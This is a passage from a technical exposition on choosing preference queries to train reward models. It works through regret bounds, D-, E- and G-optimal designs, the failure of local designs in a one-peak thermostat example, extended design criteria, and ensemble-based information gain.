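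The second stage converts reward error into regret. A small reward error can cause a wrong choice only when the two best responses are nearly tied, and that choice then adds little regret. The paper's margin condition limits how often near-ties occur. The share of prompts on which the best response beats an alternative with probability below 1/2 + t must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.75 the exponent is 3, so halving t cuts the permitted share by a factor of eight.

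The regret is then at most a constant times the squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). The power rises from 1/3 without a margin condition towards 1 when near-ties are almost absent. Putting the stages together, the regret shrinks as

N^(−m/[(d+2m)(3−2α)])

Part of the apparent gain from the margin condition comes from comparison with a weak baseline. The regret on any prompt is at most the sum of the reward errors on the best response and the chosen one. Averaging this bound over prompts gives a power of 1/2 without any margin condition, so the theorem improves on this simple argument only when α is above 1/2.

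The table shows how many times more comparisons it takes to halve each bound when m = 2, ignoring logarithms.

| Inputs | Paper's bound, no margin | Simple argument | Margin with α = 0.75 | α close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 32 | 13 | 6 |
| 2 | 512 | 64 | 23 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.1 million | 16,384 | 1,448 | 128 |

These are upper bounds, so the error of real networks may fall faster. In ordinary regression, the best possible rate for the squared error is N^(−2m/(d+2m)), with an exponent twice as large. *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) cites work showing that deep networks achieve the best rates in regression under smoothness assumptions. The rates in the table may therefore be slow partly because the proof gives a loose bound.

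In the bound, a larger network lowers the error floor but fits more noise. The theorem balances these effects with a width that depends on d and m and a depth that grows with N. For ten inputs, m = 2 and 1,000 comparisons, its formulas give about a million units per layer and 15,000 layers, so they are not useful for choosing a network's size in practice.

Luo and colleagues trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 simulated comparisons with ten inputs. Regret first fell as the networks grew and then rose, but a broad range of sizes came close to the minimum. In a second experiment, they replaced 10% to 80% of the comparisons with answers that were close to coin flips, and regret rose with the share replaced. This confirms that ambiguous answers increase regret, but it tests the margin condition only indirectly because the true reward and its near-ties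 stayed the same.

The theorem defines the estimator as the network with the highest likelihood among all networks of the chosen size, so it assumes that the optimiser finds the best fit. The paper does not cover optimisation. The proof uses this assumption in one step, which requires the fitted network to match the data at least as well as the best approximation to the true reward does. If training stops at a fit whose average loss exceeds the minimum, the bound on the expected loss grows by that excess times the same constant that weakens the rest of the bound, and collecting more comparisons does not remove this extra term.

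## Choosing queries from one fitted model

The information matrix M measures how precisely the answers so far determine the parameters. An engineer can also use it to rank questions the person has not yet answered, because a question's Fisher information depends on the model's predictions and not on the answer. The engineer can compute what M would become after each question in the pool and ask the one that improves M most. Statisticians call this local optimal design, because the calculation holds only at the current estimate. It takes little compute and often works well, but with a nonlinear reward it can keep choosing questions whose answers would never reveal that the estimate is wrong.

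### Three ways to score a question

M is a matrix, so the engineer has to reduce it to one number before ranking anything. Three choices are common:

- D-optimal selection maximizes the determinant of M. The volume of the confidence region for the parameters is proportional to 1/√(det M), so a larger determinant means a smaller region.
- E-optimal selection maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of M, which is the information about the combination of parameters that the answers constrain least.
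- G-optimal selection minimizes the largest variance of any predicted reward, max over x of ∇r(x)ᵀM⁻¹∇r(x).

When adding a single query, the D-optimal rule picks the one that most increases the determinant of M. The predicted reward at x has variance v(x) = ∇r(x)ᵀM⁻¹∇r(x). A rating at x multiplies the determinant by 1 + v(x)/σ², so the best next rating is at the outcome whose predicted reward is most uncertain. A comparison multiplies it by 1 + β²p(1 − p)gᵀM⁻¹g, so the rule favors comparisons where the reward difference is uncertain and the two options are about equally likely to be chosen.

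The three rules can lead to different queries once the model has two parameters. Suppose the height h of the reward peak in the thermostat example is also unknown, so that r = h·exp(−(x − θ)²/2), and the current estimates are h = 1 and θ = 23 °C. The engineer can collect 20 ratings at any temperatures.

| Rule | Ratings at | Standard error of height | Standard error of favourite | Largest standard error of a predicted reward |
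|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and G | 22.3 and 23.7 °C | 0.057 | 0.081 °C | 0.063 |
| E | 22 and 24 °C | 0.074 | 0.074 °C | 0.074 |

The E-optimal design estimates the favourite more accurately than the D-optimal design does, but the height less accurately, because the favourite is the less certain of the two under the D-optimal design. This trade-off depends on the units, since a standard error of 0.08 °C is not comparable with one of 0.06 units of reward. The D-optimal design is the same in any units. It is also the G-optimal design here, by a classical theorem for linear models that applies to a nonlinear model once the engineer has replaced it with its tangent at the current fit.

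If only the favourite is unknown, M is a single number and all three rules give the same result. They choose either a rating of a room one degree from the fitted favourite or a comparison between the rooms one degree above and below it.

All three rules use questions to estimate parameters that may not matter for the predictions someone needs. *An information-matching approach to optimal experimental design and active learning* (Kurniawan, Neilsen and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from those predictions and the accuracy they should have. The method computes the information matrix that this accuracy requires, then looks for the smallest weighted set of measurements whose information is at least as large in every direction. In a materials problem with 15 parameters and 2,000 candidate measurements, seven measurements were enough. An engineer who only needs to rank the rooms between 21 and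 25 °C could use the same calculation to avoid questions about other temperatures.

### The best question depends on the unknown answer

If the reward is linear, ∇r(x) is the feature vector φ(x), which does not depend on θ. If the answers are also ratings, the engineer can choose every question before the first answer arrives. The choice of comparisons depends on θ even for a linear reward, but only through the factor p(1 − p). With a nonlinear reward, ∇r(x) also depends on θ.

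In the single-peak example, the most informative room to rate is one degree from the person's favourite temperature, so the engineer would already have to know the favourite to choose that room. Suppose the estimate is 23 °C and the true favourite is 27 °C. Based on the estimate, a rating at 24 °C has a computed information of 9.2, the highest possible, but its actual information about the favourite is 0.03.

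The usual remedy is the query loop, which refits the model and recomputes the scores as answers arrive. Kurniawan and colleagues do this because Fisher information can vary greatly from one parameter value to another. If the estimate approaches the true parameters, the computed scores approach their true values. In the example, the first rating at 24 °C would come out near 0.01 instead of the predicted 0.61, so the next fit would move away from 23 °C. The loop fails when the questions chosen at a wrong estimate get the answers that estimate predicts, because refitting then doesn't correct it.

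### Neural networks

MacKay (1992) brought these ideas to neural networks in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. He scores a candidate measurement by the information its result is expected to provide, and derives three criteria that differ in what the information is about. The score uses Shannon information, so it does not depend on how anyone will later use the model. If the uncertainty about the parameters is roughly normal, the expected information from a rating is ½ log(1 + v(x)/σ²), which ranks questions in the same order as the D-optimal rule.

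MacKay warns that all three criteria assume the set of models is correct, and that this may be their main weakness. In the straight-line thermostat model, the D-optimal design puts half the ratings at 18 °C and half at 28 °C, because a line is best determined by its ends. If the favourite is 22 °C, the true reward is almost zero at both. After 100 ratings the fitted line is flat and predicts a reward of about 0.00 at 22 °C, with a standard error of 0.02, although the true reward there is 1. The residuals don't show the error either, because a line can fit any two average ratings exactly. Random questions would have included some rooms near 22 °C.

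Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, aim at prediction error directly. They split the expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance. Noise does not depend on the questions, and they assume that the bias is small, which leaves the variance. Their rule draws reference outcomes from the distribution on which the model will be used and asks the question that most reduces the average variance there. In the linearized model, a rating at x′ reduces the variance at x by

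c(x, x′)²/(σ² + v(x′))

where c(x, x′) is the covariance between the two predictions. The D-optimal rule can waste a question on an odd outcome that is uncertain only because nothing resembles it. The average-variance rule gives that outcome a low score, because learning its reward would barely change any other prediction.

Cohn and colleagues concede that the formula's assumption of nearly constant slopes may be far from true for a neural network, though the method has worked well on some problems. The method is also slow, because each new example requires inverting a matrix with a row and column for every weight and then retraining the network. With 4,096 weights, one inversion takes on the order of 70 billion multiplications. They therefore turn to two other kinds of model, mixtures of Gaussians and locally weighted regression, for which the same calculation is fast and accurate.

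### Treating only the last layer as uncertain

One way to reduce computation for networks is to calculate the information only for the last layer. The output of the final hidden layer serves as the feature vector, so the formulas for linear rewards apply. Shen and colleagues choose comparisons for language reward models this way. After each batch of answers, they retrain the whole network, which changes the features, and then recompute the scores.

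They chose D-optimality because G-optimality needs a list of the predictions that matter, and a fourth criterion, A-optimality, needs the inverse of M. A-optimality minimizes the sum of the parameters' variances. One version of their rule scores each batch on its own, and a second adds the information from earlier answers.

Finding the best batch of 125 from 20,000 candidates is intractable, so the method approximates it. It starts with all the candidates included, computes how much the determinant would fall if each one's weight were reduced slightly, and keeps the 125 with the largest effect. This effect is proportional to the candidate's leverage score, which also appears in the theory on the number of queries. The approximation does not account for overlap within the batch. Two almost identical comparisons have almost the same score, so the batch may include both, even though the second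 adds little.

To test the rule, Shen and colleagues used prompts from two Anthropic data sets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, with ten responses per prompt. In every round they drew 500 prompts and compared eight methods of selecting pairs from the same kind of pool. The alternatives to the rule included picking the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50–50, picking the pairs with the largest predicted difference, and spreading the pairs over the feature space without using the predicted choices. After each round they tested how well the reward model ranked 500 new responses to a prompt, and how good its top-ranked response was.

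The two D-optimal versions did best and varied least between runs, on three language models and with batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons. Smaller batches worked better, presumably because the scores are then more up to date. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts helped every method and helped the coin-flip rule most.

This result comes from a test in which stronger reward models gave the answers instead of people, so it leaves out disagreement between annotators. The score also treats the earlier layers as known, so it doesn't measure how much a question would help correct them. Shen and colleagues suggest that the score works because the language models' embeddings are already close to features in which the reward is linear.

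### Near-ties instead of wide intervals

Zhao and Jun argue that D- and G-optimal selection optimize the wrong objective when the model is meant to order pairs correctly. Both rules narrow confidence intervals, but whether a pair's order is settled also depends on where its interval lies.

Suppose one pair has an estimated reward difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 and another has 0.1 ± 0.4. The first interval is much wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the order is already clear. The second includes zero. Zhao and Jun score each pair by its remaining uncertainty:

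half-width of the interval − |estimated difference|

The first pair scores −0.5 and the second 0.3, so their greedy rule asks about the second.

They prove that the saving can be large in a simple case. Suppose there are d pairs, each of which depends on its own parameter. The reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small ε. A G-optimal rule keeps cycling through all the pairs until it has determined the order of the hardest one, which takes about d/ε² answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. The greedy rule stops asking about the easy pairs once their order is clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε² answers. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 answers for the G-optimal rule and 200 for the greedy rule.

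A second, more elaborate method has a guarantee that holds for any set of pairs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of the minimum any reliable method needs. The constant grows as the choices become more one-sided, from 2.8 when no reward difference (multiplied by β) exceeds 3 to about 2,750 when these differences reach 10. The proof uses a confidence bound that is valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions. So after choosing its questions adaptively, the method asks all of them again and fits the final model to the new answers.

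On the Anthropic data, with a frozen Gemma 2 model and batches of 50, the greedy remaining-uncertainty rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out choices than five alternatives did, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal selection improved quickly at first and then stalled. Picking the pairs closest to a predicted tie started slowly and nearly caught up later. The greedy score combines these two criteria, since its first term rewards uncertainty and its second penalizes a clear preference. Shen and colleagues found D-optimal selection best among eight methods, but those did not include the greedy rule, so the two results are compatible.

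It is less clear that settling near-ties is worth the labels. Misordering two options whose rewards differ by ε loses at most ε in reward, but settling their order takes about 1/ε² answers. An engineer looking for a good thermostat setting should therefore skip such pairs unless she needs a full ranking. The theory also assumes that there are no exact ties, which no number of answers could settle. And it covers only linear rewards, for which a confidence interval from the Fisher information reasonably describes which rewards are consistent with the answers.

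### Mirror peaks

With a nonlinear reward, all of these local scores can fail to identify the most useful question. Suppose the thermostat's current estimate is θ = 5, or 23 °C. A rating at 24 °C has the highest possible information, 9.2. The model predicts that this rating will be 0.61, but a person whose favourite is 25 °C would also give 0.61 on average, because 24 °C is one degree from both favourites.

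Repeating the rating therefore never separates 23 from 25 °C. After 25 ratings the standard error is 0.07 °C, but the loss still has two equally deep minima 2 °C apart. A rating at 23 °C would separate them at once, because the predicted rating there is 1.00 if the favourite is 23 °C and 0.14 if it is 25 °C. But this query scores zero, because the fitted curve is flat at its peak.

The table compares three ways to spend four ratings when the favourite is in fact 23 °C.

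| Ratings | Score per rating | Chance that 25 °C fits better than 23 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 24 °C | 9.2 | always tied |
| Two at 22 °C and two at 24 °C | 9.2 | 1.8% |
| Four at 23 °C | 0 | under 0.001% |

The first two designs have the same score, but only the rating at 22 °C can separate the two favourites, which predict 0.61 and 0.01 there. Whether the loop ever selects that rating depends on how it breaks ties. A small change in the estimate makes the scores only slightly different. At an estimate of 23.05 °C, the scores for 22 and 24 °C still differ by less than 0.1%.

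Four ratings at 23 °C are not a good design either, because they cannot distinguish 22 from 24 °C, which are equally far from 23. The same problem arises at any single temperature, so the engineer needs ratings at several.

The problem is worse for comparisons. At an estimate of 23 °C, the highest-scoring pair is 22 °C and 24 °C, with an information of 3.3. The model predicts a tie, but someone whose favourite is 28 °C dislikes both rooms and is also indifferent between them.

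Suppose the person answers this comparison 100 times and picks each room 50 times. The local 95% interval for the favourite is 22.9 to 23.1 °C, but the likelihood-ratio region also includes every favourite below about 20 °C or above about 26 °C, which is 40% of the range. A single comparison of 23 with 28 °C would do far more to rule out 28 °C than these 100 answers. Someone who likes 23 °C best picks 23 °C 95% of the time, and someone who likes 28 °C best picks 23 °C 5% of the time, so one answer changes the odds between these two favourites by a factor of about 20. Yet the local score of this question is only about 10⁻¹⁰.

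Zhao and Jun's score does not help. The model predicts no difference between 22 and 24 °C, so that pair has the most remaining uncertainty. It predicts a difference of 1.00 between 23 and 28 °C, with a standard error close to zero, so their order looks settled.

A last-layer rule avoids the trap for ratings, but by luck. In the version with an unknown height h, the last-layer weight is h, and a rating at the fitted peak determines it best. If the favourite is really 25 °C, that rating is about 0.14 instead of 1.00. Together with the rating of 0.61 at 24 °C, it is enough to recover both the height of 1 and the favourite of 25 °C. But a rule that treats only the height as uncertain would keep rating the fitted peak, which is the worst place to measure small errors in the peak's position.

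### Designing against distant alternatives

The same conflict arises in Pázman and Pronzato's circle model when the experimenter can choose how much of the circle the predictions cover. The two measurements have expected values cos(uθ) and sin(uθ), so the predictions move through an angle of u as θ goes from 0 to 1. The experimenter chooses u, which can be at most 7π/4.

A small change in θ moves the predictions further when u is larger. The information is u²/σ², so every local rule picks u = 7π/4. But the arc then covers seven-eighths of the circle, which brings its two ends close together. The ends are farthest apart at u = π, where the arc is a half-circle.

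With a noise standard deviation of 0.3 and a true θ of 0, the two designs compare as follows.

| | u = 7π/4 | u = π |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of θ | 0.055 | 0.095 |
| Distance between the predictions for 0 and 1 | 0.77 | 2.00 |
| Chance that θ = 1 fits better than the truth | 10% | 0.04% |

When the fit is near the truth, the locally best design is almost twice as precise as the alternative design. But one time in ten, the locally best design produces data that the value at the opposite end of the range fits better than a value near the truth. The alternative design makes that error 200 times rarer.

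To make this trade systematically, Pázman and Pronzato choose the design that maximizes their measure of separation from distant values, introduced earlier as a warning for fitted models. Let wᵢ be the share of queries that go to outcome xᵢ, and let θ⁰ be a reference value, such as the current estimate. The extended E-criterion is

φ(w; θ⁰) = min over θ of Σᵢ wᵢ(r(xᵢ; θ) − r(xᵢ; θ⁰))² / ‖θ − θ⁰‖²

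Values of θ very close to θ⁰ give the usual E-criterion, and distant values penalize designs that make them hard to distinguish from θ⁰. In the arc example with θ⁰ = 0, the usual E-criterion is 15.1 for the long arc and 4.9 for the half-circle. The extended criterion reverses the order, with 0.29 for the long arc and 2.00 for the half-circle, which is the best design.

The criterion also gives a bound on the error of the least-squares estimate. The best fit matches the data at least as well as the true θ does, so its predictions can differ from the true ones by at most twice the total length of the noise vector. Dividing by the criterion converts that distance into parameters:

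‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ 2‖noise‖ / √(Nφ(w; θ))

for N measurements. When the noise has its typical size, this is about 2σ/√φ. For the half-circle it is 0.42, so an error of 1 is impossible. For the long arc it is 1.11, which exceeds the whole range of θ and rules out nothing. The bound does not shrink as N grows, because the length of the noise vector grows too, so it limits large errors without describing the usual ones. It also assumes that the search found the global minimum.

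### What the protection costs

In the thermostat example, with a reference of 23 °C and ratings at whole degrees, the extended criterion is correctly zero for a design that only rates 24 °C. But the best design under this criterion puts 90% of the ratings at 23 °C and splits the rest between 22 and 24 °C. This separates 23 °C from the far ends of the range, but makes the local standard error about three times as large as under the D-optimal rule. The criterion divides by the squared distance from the reference, so a design scores well only if the predictions for distant values differ greatly from the prediction for the reference, even after the data have made those values implausible.

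Pázman and Pronzato limit this demand by replacing the squared distance D² in the denominator with D²/(1 + KD²), where K is a constant. This expression levels off for distant values. With K = 1, the best thermostat design puts 43% of the ratings at 22 °C, 43% at 24 °C and 14% at 23 °C. Its standard error is only 8% larger than the smallest possible, and its ratings can now distinguish 23 °C from 25 °C. This is a good tradeoff, but it depends on K, which the engineer has to choose.

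For a finite pool and a finite list of alternative parameter values, finding the best shares is a linear program. The computer maximizes a number t such that the design separates θ⁰ from every alternative by at least t. If the parameters can vary continuously, the computer starts with a short list of alternatives and solves the program. It then searches for the alternative that the resulting design separates least from θ⁰, adds it to the list and repeats. An example with two parameters took 0.67 seconds, and one with three parameters and 120 possible measurements took about 26 seconds.

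Finding the worst alternative is the hard step. Pázman and Pronzato start the search from 10,000 points spread over the parameter space, which is enough for two or three parameters but far too few for thousands of weights.

Neural networks also make the E-version useless as it stands. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its parameters but not its predictions, so the criterion is zero for every design. The paper's extended G-criterion is more suitable because it divides by the largest squared difference in predictions over the pool instead of by the distance between parameters. An alternative parameter setting then counts against a design only to the extent that it changes some prediction, and the engineer can leave settings with identical predictions off the list.

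The two-parameter example shows that local design can fail even without a peak or a circle. The model's predictions are polynomials in the parameters, and the reference value is (0.125, 0.125). The E-optimal design uses only two distinct measurements, and for both of them the predictions at the distant value (−0.976, 1.057) are almost exactly the same as at the reference value. The intrinsic curvature is zero for this design, so the usual check does not detect the problem. The D-optimal design adds a third measurement, which happens to remove the ambiguity. The extended E-criterion is designed to remove it, but reduces the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix from 0.37 to 0.08.

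The extended criteria still depend on the reference value θ⁰. They guard against confusing θ⁰ with other values, so the design may be poor if the true value is not θ⁰. One remedy is to maximize the worst case over all possible reference values. This can be too cautious, because a few exceptional values may be impossible to distinguish from others, which makes the worst case zero for every design. Pázman and Pronzato therefore recommend drawing a finite set of reference values at random. For each, the engineer compares the best extended value with the best local one. If the two are close for every reference value, ordinary local design is safe; otherwise, the engineer should maximize the smallest extended value over the set. For the thermostat at 23 °C, the best local value is 0.37 and the best extended value is 0.04, so local design is not safe.

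### Clustered questions and random ones

A second problem with local design is that it repeats the same measurements. In two further examples from Pázman and Pronzato, each with three parameters, the D- and E-optimal designs use only three distinct measurements, and any further ones are repeats. Three distinct measurements are just enough to fit three parameters, so the engineer cannot check the form of the model.

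Fukumizu (2000), in *Statistical active learning in multilayer perceptrons*, found that when he calculated the optimal inputs for a neural network deterministically, they sometimes crowded around one point. This caused local minima in training, which made the network harder to train. Similarly, in the thermostat example, the loss has equally deep minima at 23 and 25 °C when every rating is at 24 °C.

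His remedy is to draw the questions at random from a distribution that favours informative ones. He proposes two such methods, parametric active learning and multipoint-search active learning. Fukumizu's earlier paper, the source of the theorem on redundant units, describes how to do it with a family of distributions:

1. Fit the network to the ratings so far.
2. Adjust the parameters of the query distribution, by steepest descent, to minimize Tr[M_test M_query⁻¹], the trace in the formula for expected prediction error given earlier.
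3. Draw a batch of new questions from that distribution.
4. Refit the network and return to step 2.

Drawing a batch at random also avoids having to optimize each question separately.

In the thermostat example, suppose the estimate is 23 °C. Instead of rating 24 °C every time, the engineer draws each temperature from a normal distribution around 24 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The average information falls from 9.2 to 6.4, which raises the standard error by 20%. But the average squared difference between the predictions for 23 and 25 °C rises from zero to 0.24, six times the noise variance, so a handful of ratings is enough to tell them apart. The design with K = 1 achieves about the same separation (0.26) and raises the standard error by only 8%, but it requires a search over alternatives, while the random draw needs only the current fit.

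Step 2 also needs the inverse of the query matrix, so Fukumizu prunes redundant hidden units during training. Without pruning, the scores could become meaningless when the network is larger than it needs to be, as it usually is.

He tested the combination on a network with three hidden units when the true function needed only one. Each step added 100 ratings, up to 1,000, at inputs drawn from a mixture of four normal distributions. Averaged over 30 runs, the actively trained network had a clearly lower error than one trained on inputs drawn from the test distribution. Active training also did better in a second test, with four inputs and seven hidden units, although no network of that form could match the true function exactly. The later paper adds a test on a real problem, converting colours.

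These tests used ratings rather than comparisons, and in the first two the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, a twentieth of the thermostat's. With several hundred accurate ratings, the first fits are already good and the scores computed from them are informative. A reward model fitted to 20 noisy comparisons is likely to be worse, and its scores less informative.

Randomness helps distinguish between possible favourites whose predictions differ near the chosen question, but it helps much less in the comparison problem. Moving the 22 and 24 °C rooms by half a degree still leaves someone whose favourite is 28 °C almost indifferent between them, and a random draw that stays near those temperatures will hardly ever pair 23 with 28 °C. To find that question, the engineer has to score the pool using both favourites.

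## Choosing queries from several candidate models

An engineer can avoid the mirror-peak problem by keeping several candidate models that all fit the answers so far and asking a question on which their predictions differ. This takes more computation than a local score, because every candidate must predict the answer to every question in the pool. It also depends on having candidates that differ enough, since a hundred models from one basin can miss the same question that a single model misses.

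### Disagreement, entropy and information gain

Suppose there are M candidates, and candidate m gives probability pₘ that the person chooses a over b. Let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. The entropy of a choice with probability p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. Three query scores use these quantities:

- **Disagreement** measures how far the candidates' predictions spread. Zhou and Biyik count each candidate as a vote for the option it favours and take the variance of the votes. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, describes a version that uses the standard deviation of the probabilities pₘ instead.
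- **Entropy** is H(p̄), the uncertainty about the answer when the engineer does not know which candidate is right.
- **Information gain** is H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ). It subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the engineer did know which candidate was right.

Information gain is also the expected reduction in uncertainty about which candidate is right, because an answer gives as much information about the model as the model gives about the answer. The information about the answer is much easier to compute, since the engineer doesn't have to refit anything for each possible answer.

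Entropy alone does not distinguish between two reasons for an uncertain prediction. The candidate models may make confident but opposite predictions, in which case the answer will favour one of them. They may instead all give each answer a probability of one half, in which case the answer is noise whichever model is right. Clarke compares the second case to a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, whose label would teach a classifier little. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) likewise warns that entropy favours questions with noisy answers, so it uses information gain.

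### Two favourites for the thermostat

Suppose the engineer thinks the favourite temperature is equally likely to be 23 °C (θ = 5) or 28 °C (θ = 10). The table compares four questions. The last column gives the score from the previous section, the local information, at 23 °C.

| Question | Picks the first if favourite is 23 °C | Picks the first if favourite is 28 °C | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Local information |
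|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 or 28 °C | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| 23 or 25 °C | 93% | 49% | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 22 or 24 °C | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.3 |
| 18 or 19 °C | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the choice between 23 and 28 °C, the average prediction is 50%, so the entropy is 1 bit. Each candidate on its own gives one answer a probability of 95%, which leaves 0.28 bits of noise, and the difference is 0.72 bits. Whichever room the person picks, the probability of one favourite rises from 50% to 95%.

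The local score ranks "22 or 24 °C?" first and "23 or 28 °C?" almost last, while information gain does the opposite. Entropy gives the same score to three of the four questions, including "18 or 19 °C?", where both rooms are unpleasant whichever of the two favourites is correct. Of the 55 pairs of whole-degree temperatures, five have an entropy above 0.999 bits and an information gain below 0.001.

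Counting votes can fail in a similar way. If the first candidate were 22.99 °C instead of 23 °C, it would vote for 22 over 24 °C. The second candidate gives 24 °C a 50.03% chance, so it votes the other way. This even split gives the question the highest possible disagreement score, although both candidates give each option a chance of almost exactly 50%. The standard deviation of the probabilities avoids this mistake. It is 0.45 for the choice between 23 and 28 °C and less than 0.01 for the choice between 22 and 24 °C.

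### Without the second favourite

If the engineer removes 28 °C from the set, only one candidate is left and every question has an information gain of zero. The gains are also small if the set has many candidates but they all lie close to 23 °C. For example, if their favourites are normally distributed around 23 °C with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the gain is 0.024 bits for 22 or 24 °C and about 0.00001 bits for 23 or 28 °C. When the uncertainty is this small, information gain is roughly proportional to the Fisher information, so it gives roughly the same ranking as the local method.

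The second favourite does not need much weight for a question about it to be informative. With a 95% belief in 23 °C and 5% in 28 °C, asking for a choice between the two still has a gain of 0.17 bits. With a 1% belief in 28 °C, the gain is 0.04 bits. Including a distant alternative in the set therefore matters much more than giving it an accurate weight.

The engineer can also become overconfident when the person's favourite temperature is not among the candidates. Suppose the candidates are 23 and 28 °C but the favourite is 19 °C. The person finds both rooms unpleasant and picks one almost at random. The engineer's belief that the chosen room's temperature is the favourite then rises to 95%.

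With one parameter, the engineer can avoid this by listing possible favourites across the whole range. Suppose the list has 101 favourites from 18 to 28 °C, all equally likely at first, and the person compares 22 with 24 °C 100 times and picks each room 50 times, as in the earlier case. The local interval was 22.9 to 23.1 °C, but Bayes' rule now puts only about 4% of the belief near 23 °C, because people with very low or very high favourites would give the same answers, and the list has many more of those favourites. The best of the 55 questions then compares 19 with 27 °C and gains about 0.6 bits. Comparing 22 with 24 °C again would gain about 0.002 bits.

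Mindermann and colleagues used a list of a million possible true rewards for a larger problem, and updated the probability of each one exactly. Their simulated designer chose between reward functions for tasks with 20 features, such as buying a flight. Questions chosen for information gain led to clearly better decisions than random ones. The advantage grew with the number of answers, probably because random questions seldom address the little uncertainty that remains. A list works here because the engineer can draw the candidates in advance. For a network with thousands of weights, almost every set of weights drawn in advance would fit the answers badly, so the engineer has to find candidates by fitting networks to the answers.

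### Ensembles from different starts

The simplest way to find candidate models is to fit an ensemble, starting each member from different random weights. The random starts recommended earlier for fitting already produce one, so the engineer only has to keep all the good fits instead of only the best.

In the example with two ratings, about a fifth of random starts reached the best fit, a fifth reached the poor minimum and the rest ended on the plateau that contains the true favourite. An ensemble of five therefore has about a 68% chance of including both the best fit and the plateau, and an ensemble of 14 has a 96% chance. On average, a fifth of the members sit at the poor minimum, and their votes count as much as the others' even though it clearly doesn't fit the ratings. The engineer should use the loss limit given earlier to remove these members before computing any score.

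An ensemble is also not a sample from the posterior, because the share of members in a region depends on how many starting points lead there, which can differ from the region's probability. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes a partial remedy called anchored ensembling. A penalty pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior, which makes the ensemble approximate the posterior. The penalty would also spread out members on a plateau, where nothing else moves them.

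Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions, since many of a network's minima are copies of one another. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained several image classifiers from different initial weights and measured how often two of them gave the same image different labels. These networks had similar accuracy but disagreed on many images, while snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed.

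They also produced new networks from one trained network in four ways: stepping in random directions, randomly switching off units, and drawing weights from two kinds of normal distribution fitted to the last part of training. The new networks' predictions stayed close to those of the original. At the same accuracy, networks trained from separate starts differed more from each other, and the gap was larger for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

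### Do the members need separate basins?

Later work complicates this explanation. According to the permutation hypothesis, independently trained wide networks lie in the same basin once their hidden units are reordered to match. If so, separate basins would mostly be copies of one another, and one basin would contain all the variety an ensemble needs.

In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested this with ensembles of five image classifiers. They averaged the members' weights to check whether the members shared a basin. For separately trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the averaged network was 72 percentage points less accurate than the members. Reordering the units to match across networks reduced the drop to 15 points. On two harder data sets, it reduced drops of 68 and 54 points only to 41 and 45. Differences in unit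 order therefore explain part of the separation, but reordering did not bring whole ensembles into one basin.

They then built ensembles inside one basin by training one network for a while and continuing several copies from that point, each with the data in a different order. The table gives the percentage of images that each ensemble classified correctly.

| Data set | Separate starts | Shared early training |
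|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.9 | 59.8 |

On the easy task, an ensemble from a single basin did almost as well as one from several basins, but on the harder tasks it scored two to three points lower. Lion and colleagues closed much of this gap by training the members of a single-basin ensemble to imitate networks from other basins. This suggests that one basin can contain a good variety of functions, but they found no way to obtain that variety without first training networks in other basins.

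The experiment with shared early training suggests that reward models trained further from the same earlier fit can all end in the same basin, even if that fit came from only a few passes through the data. The members of such an ensemble may therefore appear independent when they are not, so at least some of them need fresh starting weights.

None of these experiments used reward models, and the image classifiers had tens of thousands of labels. A few dozen comparisons rule out far fewer functions, so separately trained reward models can differ more. The engineer can compare their predictions over the query pool to check whether they do differ on the questions that matter.

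Ensembles are usually small because each extra member requires another training run. The survey reports that five members are common and that returns diminish beyond five. Zhou and Biyik's results for reward networks fit this only roughly. With 5 to 75 members, the final log-likelihood per test answer stayed between −0.54 and −0.46. With 100 members it rose to −0.31, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the observed answer from about 0.6 to 0.73. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the jump may be partly due to chance.

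### Approximate posteriors around one fit

Several cheaper methods start from one trained network and generate candidates around it.

Dropout generates candidate models by randomly switching off units in a network. Fort and colleagues found that these variants make predictions close to the original network's. The spread of their predictions also depends on the share of units the engineer switches off, which is not directly related to how much the answers have narrowed down the reward model.

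A Laplace approximation draws weights from a normal distribution centred on the fit, so it covers only one basin. After the 100 tied answers in the thermostat example, nearly every favourite temperature it drew would be between 22.9 and 23.1 °C.

Last-layer sampling keeps the hidden layers fixed and samples only the output weights, using a Markov chain. The chain moves through the weights in random steps and visits each region in proportion to its probability. With the hidden layers fixed, the reward is linear in the output weights, so with a normal prior the posterior has a single peak and the sampler can approximate it accurately, including any skew. Every sample uses the same features, which may matter little in a wide network because 64 hidden outputs can combine into many different reward functions. But in the thermostat model with an unknown height, the last layer contains only the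 height, so every sample has the same favourite temperature.

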